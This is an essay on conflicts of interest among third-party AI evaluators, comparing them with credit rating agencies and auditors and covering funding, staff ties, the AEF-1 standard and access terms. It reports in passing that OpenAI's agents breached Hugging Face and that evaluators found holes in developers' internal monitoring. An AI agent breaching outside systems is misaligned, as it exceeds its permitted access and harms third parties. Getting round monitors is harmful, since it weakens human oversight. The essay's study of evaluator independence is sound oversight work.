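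*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses a credit rating agency's model outputs for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The agency made the AAA slice larger than its model implied in 84% of cases, by an average of 12.1% of the CDO. Where the model was least favourable, it allowed 42.6% of the CDO to be rated AAA, but the agency allowed 69.4%. Where the model was most favourable, it allowed 85.3%, and the agency added almost nothing. These are the adjustments a bank would want from an agency that was trying to give every deal a saleable AAA slice.

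The manager's experience, insurance and other protections could have justified departing from the agency's model, but they did not explain the adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Before April 2007, more than nine in ten of the AAA slices met only the agency's default standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the slices would have been rated BBB on average, a difference of $86 billion in value across the sample. In the version published three years later, Griffin and Tang (2012) add that the adjustments led to increasingly large AAA slices.

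Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* compares two teams inside one agency that used the same model. The ratings team dealt with the banks and helped bring in business, while the surveillance team monitored CDOs after their sale and had much less contact with clients. For 355 CDOs that both teams assessed within six months of each other, the surveillance team judged the underlying assets to be at least one notch lower in quality than the ratings team did in 37% of cases, and at least one notch higher in 10%. Later downgrades were worse for CDOs whose assets the surveillance team had thought more likely to default together than the ratings team had assumed, so the surveillance team's less optimistic figures were also more accurate. The gap between the teams remained for CDOs whose asset pools were already nearly complete, and it existed before the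 mortgage market deteriorated in 2007.

The surveillance team worked somewhat like the backcheckers in Gujarat, except that nobody acted on its results. By its figures, about one CDO in five had a AAA slice that failed the agency's own AAA test, and the agency had not downgraded any of those slices by the time of the team's first report. An AI evaluator could also have staff with no contact with the developer redo the analysis, but readers would benefit only if the evaluator published both results or had to explain any difference.

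### What happened when a competitor arrived

Policymakers often propose more competition as a remedy. Fitch was a minor agency until a series of mergers, and its share of bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) could compare how S&P and Moody's behaved under more and less competition.

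Ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. A one-standard-deviation increase in competition was associated with a one-notch higher rating for about one company in five, or one in nine when each company was compared only with itself. Ratings also explained less of the variation in the interest rates that investors demanded, and S&P's ratings became worse at predicting default. Companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch's market share was at the 25th percentile, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was at the 75th.

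These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly an investment-grade rating indicated that a company would not default. The table uses assumed rates close to those in the sample, with half of companies having such a rating and 1% defaulting within three years.

| | Little competition from Fitch | More competition from Fitch |
|---|---|---|
| Default risk below investment grade, relative to investment grade | 7.7 times | 2.2 times |
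| Share of defaulting companies that had been investment grade | 11% | 31% |
| Likelihood ratio of an investment-grade rating | 4.4 | 1.6 |

The second ratio is close to the ratio for a passing pollution reading in Gujarat when plants chose their own auditors. But the default figures come from a single specification, and the fall may be partly due to chance.

Becker and Milbourn could not assign Fitch to industries at random, so it might have grown fastest where S&P and Moody's were already doing poor work or where defaults were hard to predict. They point out that companies' accounts predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute their conclusion in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, finding no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries.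 *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that S&P and Moody's rated governments higher after Fitch gained market share and lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The effect of competition may therefore depend on which agency enters the market and how.

The evidence of harm is stronger for CDOs. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that agencies raised their ratings above what their models implied when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Slices rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than slices with only one AAA rating, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. If banks had merely picked the most favourable of several honest ratings, the slices with two AAA ratings should have been safer. In the earlier arithmetic, a second pass adds little if the same sponsor can influence both evaluators,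 but here a second AAA rating seems to have been a sign of higher risk.

### Whether investors saw through inflated ratings

Inflated ratings do less damage if readers know about the inflation and adjust for it. Evidence on whether they do is mixed and varies by type of reader.

In Herpfer and Maturana's study, banks charged a spread over the benchmark interest rate that was about 6% larger when a loan gave rating agencies a one standard deviation stronger incentive to avoid a downgrade. Investors in mortgage securities also seem to have made some allowance for agencies' incentives. Efing and Hau report that He, Qian and Strahan found investors demanding higher yields on securities from issuers with a large market share, the clients that agencies had most reason to please.

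Later buyers of the loans adjusted much less. Herpfer and Maturana had prices for 75 loans that traded after the original banks sold them. At first, loans with costly downgrades were 1.3% cheaper than the others. The discount began to shrink about a year after the loan was made, and three years on these loans were about 2% more expensive. The banks were also more likely to sell such loans, and sold them sooner. The sample is small, but it suggests that the banks, which were best able to spot a biased rating, passed the risk to buyers who were worse at it. The banks then had little reason to complain to the agency.

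Griffin and Tang compared the two teams and found that interest rates on CDOs at the time of sale did not reflect the later, harsher assessment, which investors could not see. Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's higher ratings in 1974 cut interest rates on the affected bonds by about 0.1 percentage points. Issuers could hardly have gained that much if investors had fully allowed for the publicly known change in who paid for the ratings.

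Readers evidently allowed for bias when they could see signs of it, such as the client's size or the loan's terms. Buyers of the CDOs could have known that rating agencies had a general conflict of interest, but they needed to know which AAA slices the agency had inflated. Similarly, disclosing who funds an AI evaluator can reveal a conflict of interest, but not which of its reports are biased.

Inflated credit ratings still carried information. Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a think-tank report that defends the issuer-pays model, finds that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones, even among the mortgage securities and CDOs at the centre of the 2008 crisis. But an agency can rank securities correctly and still overstate how safe the top grade is. Agencies downgraded thousands of these securities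 by up to ten notches in 2007 and 2008, and investors who had taken AAA to mean almost no risk were worse served than those who used ratings to choose between two CDOs. Likewise, a lenient evaluator's scores may help a customer compare two AI models, but a ministry deciding whether a model is safe enough to use needs scores that are accurate in absolute terms.

Regulation also kept up demand for ratings, whether or not they were accurate. Efing and Hau cite a count of at least 44 US Securities and Exchange Commission rules that referred to ratings by June 2008. John Moody sold the first ratings in a printed volume in 1909, when no law or mandate required anybody to use them. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, find that these ratings still moved bond prices, so investors evidently thought them informative.

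### Arthur Andersen and the price of a lost reputation

The auditor Arthur Andersen is the standard test of whether reputation disciplines a certifier. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, together roughly 1% of Andersen's American revenue. Under reputation models, a little over a 1% chance of discovery should therefore have been enough for the firm to refuse any improper request. Andersen nevertheless approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The models treat a certifier as one decision-maker, but the partners who handled Enron worked mostly in Houston, where it was by far their most important client. An AI evaluator with many funders could have the same weakness if one team depends on one developer.

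In January 2002 Andersen admitted that its staff had shredded a large number of Enron documents. *Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell relative to the market over the next three days, and that clients of the Houston office lost more. Investors apparently trusted those companies' accounts less, although nobody had found anything wrong with them. *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal* (Nelson, Price and Rountree, 2008) objects that other news on those days, some of it bad for energy companies, could explain the fall.

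Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, studied the scandal at ComROAD, a German technology company that KPMG had audited and that had invented most of its sales. KPMG's other German clients lost about 3% of their value around the main events, and more of them than usual changed auditor that year. German shareholders could rarely sue auditors successfully, so the loss probably reflected doubts about KPMG's work rather than the loss of an auditor they could sue.

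Andersen lost its clients within months and stopped auditing public companies in August 2002. So a certifier's customers will leave if the scandal is public and easy to understand and rivals can take over the work. Neither condition held for rating agencies after 2008, when all the large ones had inflated ratings. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle American government claims over its mortgage ratings, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that agencies became more willing to make costly downgrades after S&P's settlement, although their data end less than two years after it. They also found no change after the 2008 crisis.

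### Consulting bans and rotation

Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* judged in 2016 that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act's limits on consulting for audit clients seemed to be working so far. It contrasted auditors with Moody's, which earned $1.2 billion in 2015 from services other than ratings. However, the absence of another Enron is weak evidence that the limits work, because the same law changed much else about auditing.

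Studies of consulting fees from just before the ban reached different results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies paying their auditors more for other services showed more signs of managing their reported earnings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors with large consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a struggling client might not survive. Whether to issue such a warning is a public judgement that later events can prove wrong, whereas small adjustments to earnings rarely come to light. The two results are therefore compatible with auditors being lenient only where it is unlikely to be noticed.

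Rotation means changing the auditor after a fixed period, so that auditor and client don't become too comfortable with each other. Italy has for decades required listed companies to change audit firms at least every nine years. Cameran and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that the quality of audited earnings there was lower in a new auditor's first three years than later, when the auditor knew the company better. Gujarat's three-year limit on pollution auditors did not stop them from misreporting, because plants still chose the next auditor.

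Changing the person in charge of an audit may work better than changing the firm. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, used Chinese records of the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. This may be partly because partners take more care when they know a colleague will soon read their files. AI evaluators are too few and too specialised for developers to replace every few years, but they could rotate the people who lead each evaluation.

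### Where the comparison with AI evaluation holds

The markets for credit ratings and financial audits resemble AI evaluation in the features that most affect the incentive to slant a report. A few certifiers serve clients who usually choose and pay them, and a small number of clients bring in much of the business. Mortgage securities are the closest parallel because they were new and complex, and few buyers could check them.

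Credit ratings can be tested for accuracy much better than AI evaluations can. Becker and Milbourn had enough defaults to measure how well S&P's ratings predicted them. Even so, they describe feedback on ratings as slow and imprecise, and feedback on the rare dangers that AI evaluators look for is even slower.

Bonds also have market prices, which give researchers a second measure of credit risk to compare with each rating and show whether investors believed it. AI models have no similar measure of safety, though insurance premiums might eventually provide one if insurers begin to set them model by model. Credit ratings also share one scale. Griffin and Tang could detect inflated AAA ratings because the agency had published what AAA was supposed to mean. If an evaluator calls a risk "low" without defining the word, researchers have no standard to check the claim against.

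The law requires listed companies to be audited every year, so an auditor who becomes strict may lose a client to a rival but will not reduce the total demand for audits. AI developers, however, can often go without an evaluation report if they dislike strict evaluators.

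## Payment, funding and staff ties of AI evaluators

Critics have documented many ties between AI evaluators and AI companies, including free services, shared investors, talks about jobs and a marriage. None of these critics points to a falsified report, and nobody has publicly documented a developer paying for a false evaluation of its model. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers in Gujarat could prove misreporting only by repeating the auditors' measurements, and outsiders rarely get to repeat an AI evaluator's tests. The ties show where an evaluator has a motive to slant a report, and sometimes in which direction.

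### Donations and free tokens

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people who work at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Under this policy, OpenAI paid nothing for METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic paid nothing for METR's November 2026 assessment, for which METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

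Donations to METR have grown quickly. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced METR's first large grant, about $17 million from a funding initiative housed at TED. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments, according to its *Updates*. That is seven times CAISSI's yearly budget, although donors may spread payments over several years.

AI companies give METR free tokens (the units in which they bill the use of their models), which METR uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several companies provide free access for research even when METR is not evaluating anything for them. A company annoyed by a report could withdraw this access.

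METR could avoid the problem for released models by paying for its tokens, which it can probably now afford, but donors' money would then go to the companies it evaluates. METR would still depend on those companies for access to unreleased models, which are not for sale and matter most for its work.

METR charges developers no fee that they could cut, but donors support it partly because developers give it access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on evaluators, said evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She did not name the evaluators or give an example of a finding that one had left out.

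### Where the donors' money comes from

Critics also object to the donors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) maps the links around the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to base giving on evidence and has long supported research on the dangers of AI.

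METR has received donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. METR also receives donations from staff at Jane Street, which has invested in Anthropic. METR bans donations from people who work for AI companies but not from the companies' shareholders, who may have more at stake.

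Bak-Coleman expects some to reply that certain donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles, so they no longer gain personally when the shares rise, and that former AI company employees have sold their shares or changed their minds about the companies. He answers that he is concerned about the structure, whatever the individuals intend, and that the public would not accept the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. The comparison is a fair test of how the arrangement looks, but it is less helpful for estimating bias, because an oil company that sets up a charity to assess its own pollution has chosen the assessor, whereas Anthropic did not choose METR's donors.

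It is also unclear which way such donors would bias a report. Curi reports that people have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism as well as to the companies. People in that movement tend to think advanced AI is very dangerous, so their influence might make a report too alarming. By the earlier arithmetic, unfavourable reports from an evaluator biased towards alarm are weaker evidence, while its favourable reports keep their full weight. A donor who wants his Anthropic shares to rise would have the opposite effect. Nobody has shown that any donor asked for a particular result.

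Shared donors matter most when a developer cites several evaluators at once. If one sponsor could have corrupted two evaluators, a passing result from the second adds little to the first. Sharing a donor is a much looser connection, so the second result probably keeps most of its value. But organisations with the same donors and former colleagues may also agree too readily about which dangers are worth testing for. A METR board member who used to be its chief operating officer was also a founding adviser to Transluce, and OpenAI engaged both organisations as assessors in November.

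### Evaluators that the companies pay

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already had a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Similarly, American rules generally forbid auditors from going into business with the companies they audit.

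One argument against applying this rule to AI is that big consultancies have staff and auditing experience that small non-profits lack, and nearly all of them sell AI services. Another is that a consultancy with other clients has more to lose from a scandal, as the reputation models suggest. This second argument is weaker for Accenture, because the business it could lose includes its business with Anthropic, and a harsh report might endanger that sooner than a lenient one would. Anthropic has said that the standards for funding evaluators are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

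LMArena, which runs the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, is the clearest example of an evaluator that sells to the companies it ranks. In January 2026 LMArena (2026) announced it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies, and it names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with. Less than four months after the paid service launched, customers were using it at a rate of more than $30 million a year. One of LMArena's investors, Lightspeed Venture Partners, also led a large funding round for Anthropic in 2025.

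LMArena responds that its methods are open and its rankings reflect the preferences of millions of users. This makes it hard for its staff to skew a score, but it doesn't prevent the problem in the simulation by Dave and colleagues, where the evaluator falsified nothing but sold richer developers more attempts. Because LMArena measures which answers users prefer, not safety, a distorted ranking would mislead customers more than it would endanger anyone.

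METR, Apollo Research and Transluce belong to a small group of evaluators that are mostly non-profits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. A non-profit has no owners to enrich, but it can still charge AI companies for its work.

Taxpayers fund government institutes, so the institutes don't depend on developers for money, but politicians can still put pressure on them, as the worries about CAISI show. Government bodies also pay other evaluators. METR receives money from both the British institute and the European AI Office, which gives it some protection from any single source of pressure.

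### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute about evaluator funding concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly secret mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, published it in November 2024. The next month OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. It became widely known only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

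Epoch said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for openness. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping some problems that OpenAI had never seen. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10% in Epoch's test. This does not prove that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model was not the version that OpenAI had tested in December, it probably used less computing power, and the two tests used somewhat different problems.

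No score was shown to be false, but readers in December 2024 could not judge the scores because they did not know that the company reporting the result had paid for the test and held most of the answers. A contract that hides the sponsor does more damage than the sponsorship, since readers cannot allow for funding they don't know about. The later test helped because Epoch published the result even though it was less favorable to its own sponsor.

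Epoch AI now lists its clients and major donors publicly. In *Funders*, it commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and it considers editorial independence, among other things, when choosing partners. OpenAI has remained a client. In 2026, OpenAI commissioned an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a new set of open problems, and Google DeepMind commissioned an evaluation of its own mathematics system on FrontierMath. Epoch has also worked for xAI, Anthropic and METR.

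Companies are probably not Epoch's main source of money. Coefficient Giving, a large donor in effective altruism, has given it about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch publishes the size of most donations but not of its contracts, so readers can see that OpenAI is a client but not how much of Epoch's income it provides. Coefficient Giving's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

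Epoch also holds semiconductor and AI stocks in a diversified portfolio. It argues that the gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. An accounting firm could not hold shares in a company it audits. An argument against applying this rule to Epoch is that most of its work is research on trends, where an error would hardly move a share price. The case for the rule is stronger when an organisation reports on the safety of a particular company's models.

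### Job talks and staff moves

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 involved an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that METR disclosed this. Under a stricter rule for American accountants, anyone considering a job with an audit client has to tell their firm and leave the engagement until the talks are over.

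The conclusions do not appear to favour Anthropic. METR found that the company's public risk report understated how much its AI development was speeding up, which was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, is harder to classify. It was alarming for people worried about safety, but investors may have liked it, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it isn't obvious whether a conflicted evaluator would overstate or understate the figure.

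Other moves between developers and evaluators are just as easy to document:

- An economist left OpenAI and joined METR, which credits him in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. That report evaluated OpenAI among others.
- A researcher who had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
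- An Anthropic employee left for METR in 2026, according to Curi.
- One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project.

A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. By that account, the investigator was not married to a board member while investigating. The public record does not show whether the two knew during the investigation that an appointment was possible.

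Staff ties can also work against a developer. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed it was because of how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Both had previously worked for evaluators, Balesni at Apollo Research and Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. If so, the friendships that critics see as a source of bias may have been one of the few ways evaluators learned what a developer had not told them.

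AI companies and safety officials defend the moves by pointing out that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to measuring what their models can do. This is a good argument against barring former employees from evaluation. There are only a few hundred specialists in the world, so a long ban could leave some evaluators without anyone who understands how the models are trained. The argument doesn't apply to disclosure, because listing each team member's employers over the past four years would take an evaluator about an hour and wouldn't restrict whom it could use.

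Friendship is harder to write rules for. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) appreciates the disclosure but thinks it understates the problem. He argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from work on Anthropic if its staff were held to the standards for legally required audits, because accountants count as conflicted if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly for this reason and partly because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

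This seems too strong as a verdict on METR's reports, though it may be right about METR's power. METR found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 and in OpenAI's in October, and publicly reported finding them. An evaluator controlled by its friends would not do this. But developers benefit from learning about holes in their monitoring, so these cases don't show how METR would handle a finding that a developer badly wanted to suppress.

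### Anthropic's stake in Goodfire

Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. In November 2026 Goodfire became an assessor inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The public announcements of the investment and the agreement do not show whether Anthropic still holds the shares or has any control over Goodfire.

A conflict of interest usually makes an evaluator lenient, but this one would make it harsh. If Goodfire favoured its investor, Anthropic, its criticisms of OpenAI would be less reliable and its praise more so. Separately from the report, the investment creates a confidentiality risk, because Goodfire's researchers will see material that Anthropic would like to have. OpenAI presumably knew about the investment when it chose Goodfire, and it had good reason to protect itself. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi counted all four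 of OpenAI's assessors as credible choices.

Investment in evaluators by AI developers could become common, because the companies that understand evaluation tools best are the most likely to buy shares in the firms that make them. Banning these investments would cut small evaluators off from a natural source of capital. Requiring developers to give up voting rights and access to information would address most of the concern about conflicts of interest, though the evaluator would still be worth more if its investor did well.

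### What AEF-1 asks and what it misses

Disclosures of this kind mostly follow AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which includes a checklist that evaluators publish with their reports. METR contributed to writing it, and NPR identifies the Forum's chair as Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance. The organisations that the standard covers therefore helped to write it. Accountants in the United States also helped to write the standards that covered them until 2002, when the Sarbanes–Oxley Act gave this job to a new public board.

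The clause on control requires that the developer did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The clause on disclosure requires the evaluator to state clearly any potential conflicts of interest that bear on the evaluation. Under that clause come more specific questions, including one about shares and one asking whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman examined these clauses after people involved in the Forum answered his first article by pointing him to the standard. He found five gaps:

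| Subject | What AEF-1 covers | What gets past it, according to Bak-Coleman |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation | A job the evaluator has just left, past consulting, a pending job offer |
| Control | Control by the developer under evaluation | Control by one of its competitors |
| Family and friends | Shares held directly by spouses and dependants | Shares held by a brother or sister, and close friendships |
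| Future access | No clause that can remove the pressure | Leniency in the hope of another invitation |
| Donors | Control and conflicts of the evaluator itself | Donors' own stakes in AI companies |

The gap on employment is the least defensible. The METR evaluator in job talks with Anthropic could truthfully leave the checklist's answer at "No", because job talks are not employment. METR disclosed the talks anyway, in a separate section, which was more than the standard required. Bak-Coleman found nothing in the *Frontier Risk Report*'s checklist about the economist who had moved from OpenAI. He contrasts this with the journal PNAS, which asks authors about competing interests in the 48 months before submission, a rule the checklist could adopt by adding one sentence.

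When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, they count a panel member's tie to a competitor's product as relevant. Members with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. This partial recusal would suit AI evaluation well, because a conflicted specialist could still run tests and explain the results while somebody else wrote the conclusions. Very small teams would struggle to divide the work this way.

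AEF-1 partly addresses ties to competitors. If OpenAI controlled an evaluator that was assessing Anthropic, the clause on control would not forbid it, but the question about shares would require the evaluator to disclose OpenAI's stake. Bak-Coleman accepts this. Whether disclosure is enough depends on whether readers know how much to discount the evaluator's findings, and the experiments with conflicted advisers suggest that they discount too little.

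His point about future access is the most important of the five and the hardest to fix by rewriting the standard. Every evaluator hopes to return, so disclosing that hope does not tell readers which reports to trust less. Banning fees that depend on the result does not remove the pressure either. Only a developer or a legislature can do that, by guaranteeing access whatever the last report concluded.

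Some of Bak-Coleman's complaints matter less. He objects that AEF-1 is far longer than the one-page policy of the main body of medical journal editors, and that about a third of its 39 references are to the drafters' own work. AEF-1 is longer partly because it covers other working conditions besides conflicts of interest. His complaint that it ignores a large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields is stronger, because that literature contains wording that could fill most of the gaps he found.

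METR's own policy goes further than the checklist. It has staff write down every potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would trust the assessment materially less. The test is sensible, but METR applies it to its own staff. An outside body could apply the same test and would be less tempted to pass them.

### Paying evaluators some other way

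Evaluation costs little compared with AI development, so the main difficulty is who controls the money. If the field had 300 full-time specialists, each costing $500,000 a year including computing, it would cost $150 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, so either company's investment would more than cover that cost.

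The most popular proposal is a pooled fund. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants companies and governments to contribute jointly so that developers no longer pay their evaluators directly. She compares direct payment to the system that let bond sellers shop for ratings before 2008. Anthropic has endorsed pooling, although it pays Accenture directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund financed by the leading developers, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the initial funding. It argues that philanthropy has filled the funding gap so far but is too unpredictable to support the field.

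A voluntary funding pool would weaken a developer's threat to withdraw money but not remove it. If five developers contributed equally and one left because an evaluator was too strict, that evaluator would lose a fifth of its income, just as it would by losing one of five equal clients. But every other evaluator would also lose a fifth, so leaving would be a poor way to punish one of them. The bigger risk is that the industry would control the fund. The Frontier Model Forum's members are the companies under evaluation, and if they chose the recipients together, an evaluator that upset one of them might put all its income at risk.

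A compulsory levy would fix the first problem. Developers would have to pay it as long as they built advanced models, as banks in many countries pay for their own supervision. The body that distributed the money would become the obvious target for lobbying and would need its own rules on job negotiations and shareholdings. Companies might also object to paying for evaluators they consider hostile, and this objection has some force if the field's donors and staff lean towards alarm about AI.

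An insurer that covers a developer's losses has a direct interest in accurate reports, since it pays when a favourable report turns out to be wrong. If it chose the evaluator, it would have little reason to prefer a lenient one. This arrangement should work best for frequent, moderate harms such as leaked data, because insurers can compare claims with past reports and drop evaluators whose clients keep having accidents. It would work badly for catastrophes, because an insurer can lose no more than it owns and would probably exclude the worst cases from its policies. Insurers that buy bonds have also favoured generous ratings when those ratings lower their own capital requirements.

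A regulator could choose evaluators and pay them from public money or a levy. This comes closest to the random assignment and central payment that worked in Gujarat. Since only a few AI evaluators can do each kind of test, the regulator could draw at random from two or three qualified ones. The main objection is political pressure, because governments that want their own companies to win a race may not want strict results. A regulator would also have to pay enough to recruit, and Barnes has described METR as competing with AI companies for staff.

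These proposals can be combined, with a levy supplying the money, a regulator assigning evaluators, and donors still paying for evaluators that developers did not invite. Several independent sources of money are better than one, because someone would have to influence all of them to produce a false report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field also needs a viable business model, since an evaluator that may close next year is easier to pressure.

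### What the new laws require

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law requires developers to be evaluated, but it does not by itself stop them from looking for a lenient auditor. To prevent that, someone other than the developer's managers would have to choose the auditor.

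American law on financial audits offers a compromise in which the company pays, but since 2002 a committee of independent directors has had to appoint the auditor and set its fee. Under the White House accord of September 2026, a board committee only reads the AI auditors' reports. Directors owe their duty to shareholders, who have a stronger interest in an honest account of the company's finances than in one of the dangers it creates for others. Even a very independent committee might therefore choose an AI auditor that was careful about risks to the company but relaxed about risks to the public.

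In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and another that creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the most powerful developers should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Bauer-Kahan, who supported both laws, says that evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they evaluate and that this can create a conflict of interest.

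A registry of AI evaluators could start to build the track record that reputation depends on if it showed who had paid each evaluator, who had worked for whom and what each had concluded. If it only listed approved names, it could do harm by making a lenient evaluator look as trustworthy as a strict one.

Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to satisfy a law, and that this makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Both effects are plausible, and which one dominates probably depends on whether developers are judged by the existence of a report or by its contents. Credit rating rules mostly relied on the existence of a rating, and demand for ratings survived their worst failures.

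## Access and publication rights of AI evaluators

Even if a regulator chose every evaluator and a levy paid for them all, developers would still hold the unreleased models and internal records that evaluators most need. A developer decides how long evaluators have access and what they can see, and under many contracts it can also block publication. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced new terms on access and publication. The two companies' terms differ enough to affect what readers can learn from the resulting reports.

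### Shaping a report without paying for it

The simplest way for a developer to shape a report is to choose who writes it. It does not need a dishonest evaluator if it can invite an honest specialist in an area where it expects no problems. An evaluator may also hope to do business with the developer. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it can expect other offers.

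After the first evaluation, the developer decides whether to invite the evaluator back. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 blog post, reported that METR seemed to have had no special access to new models since it evaluated GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. Many people in AI safety had thought that METR had regular early access. An evaluator's access can lapse like this without any public refusal.

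Evaluators' worry about whether developers will invite outsiders in future has affected at least one important report. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine its internal records. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article in The Indian Express, describes how the researchers then edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stood by their findings and said the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions.

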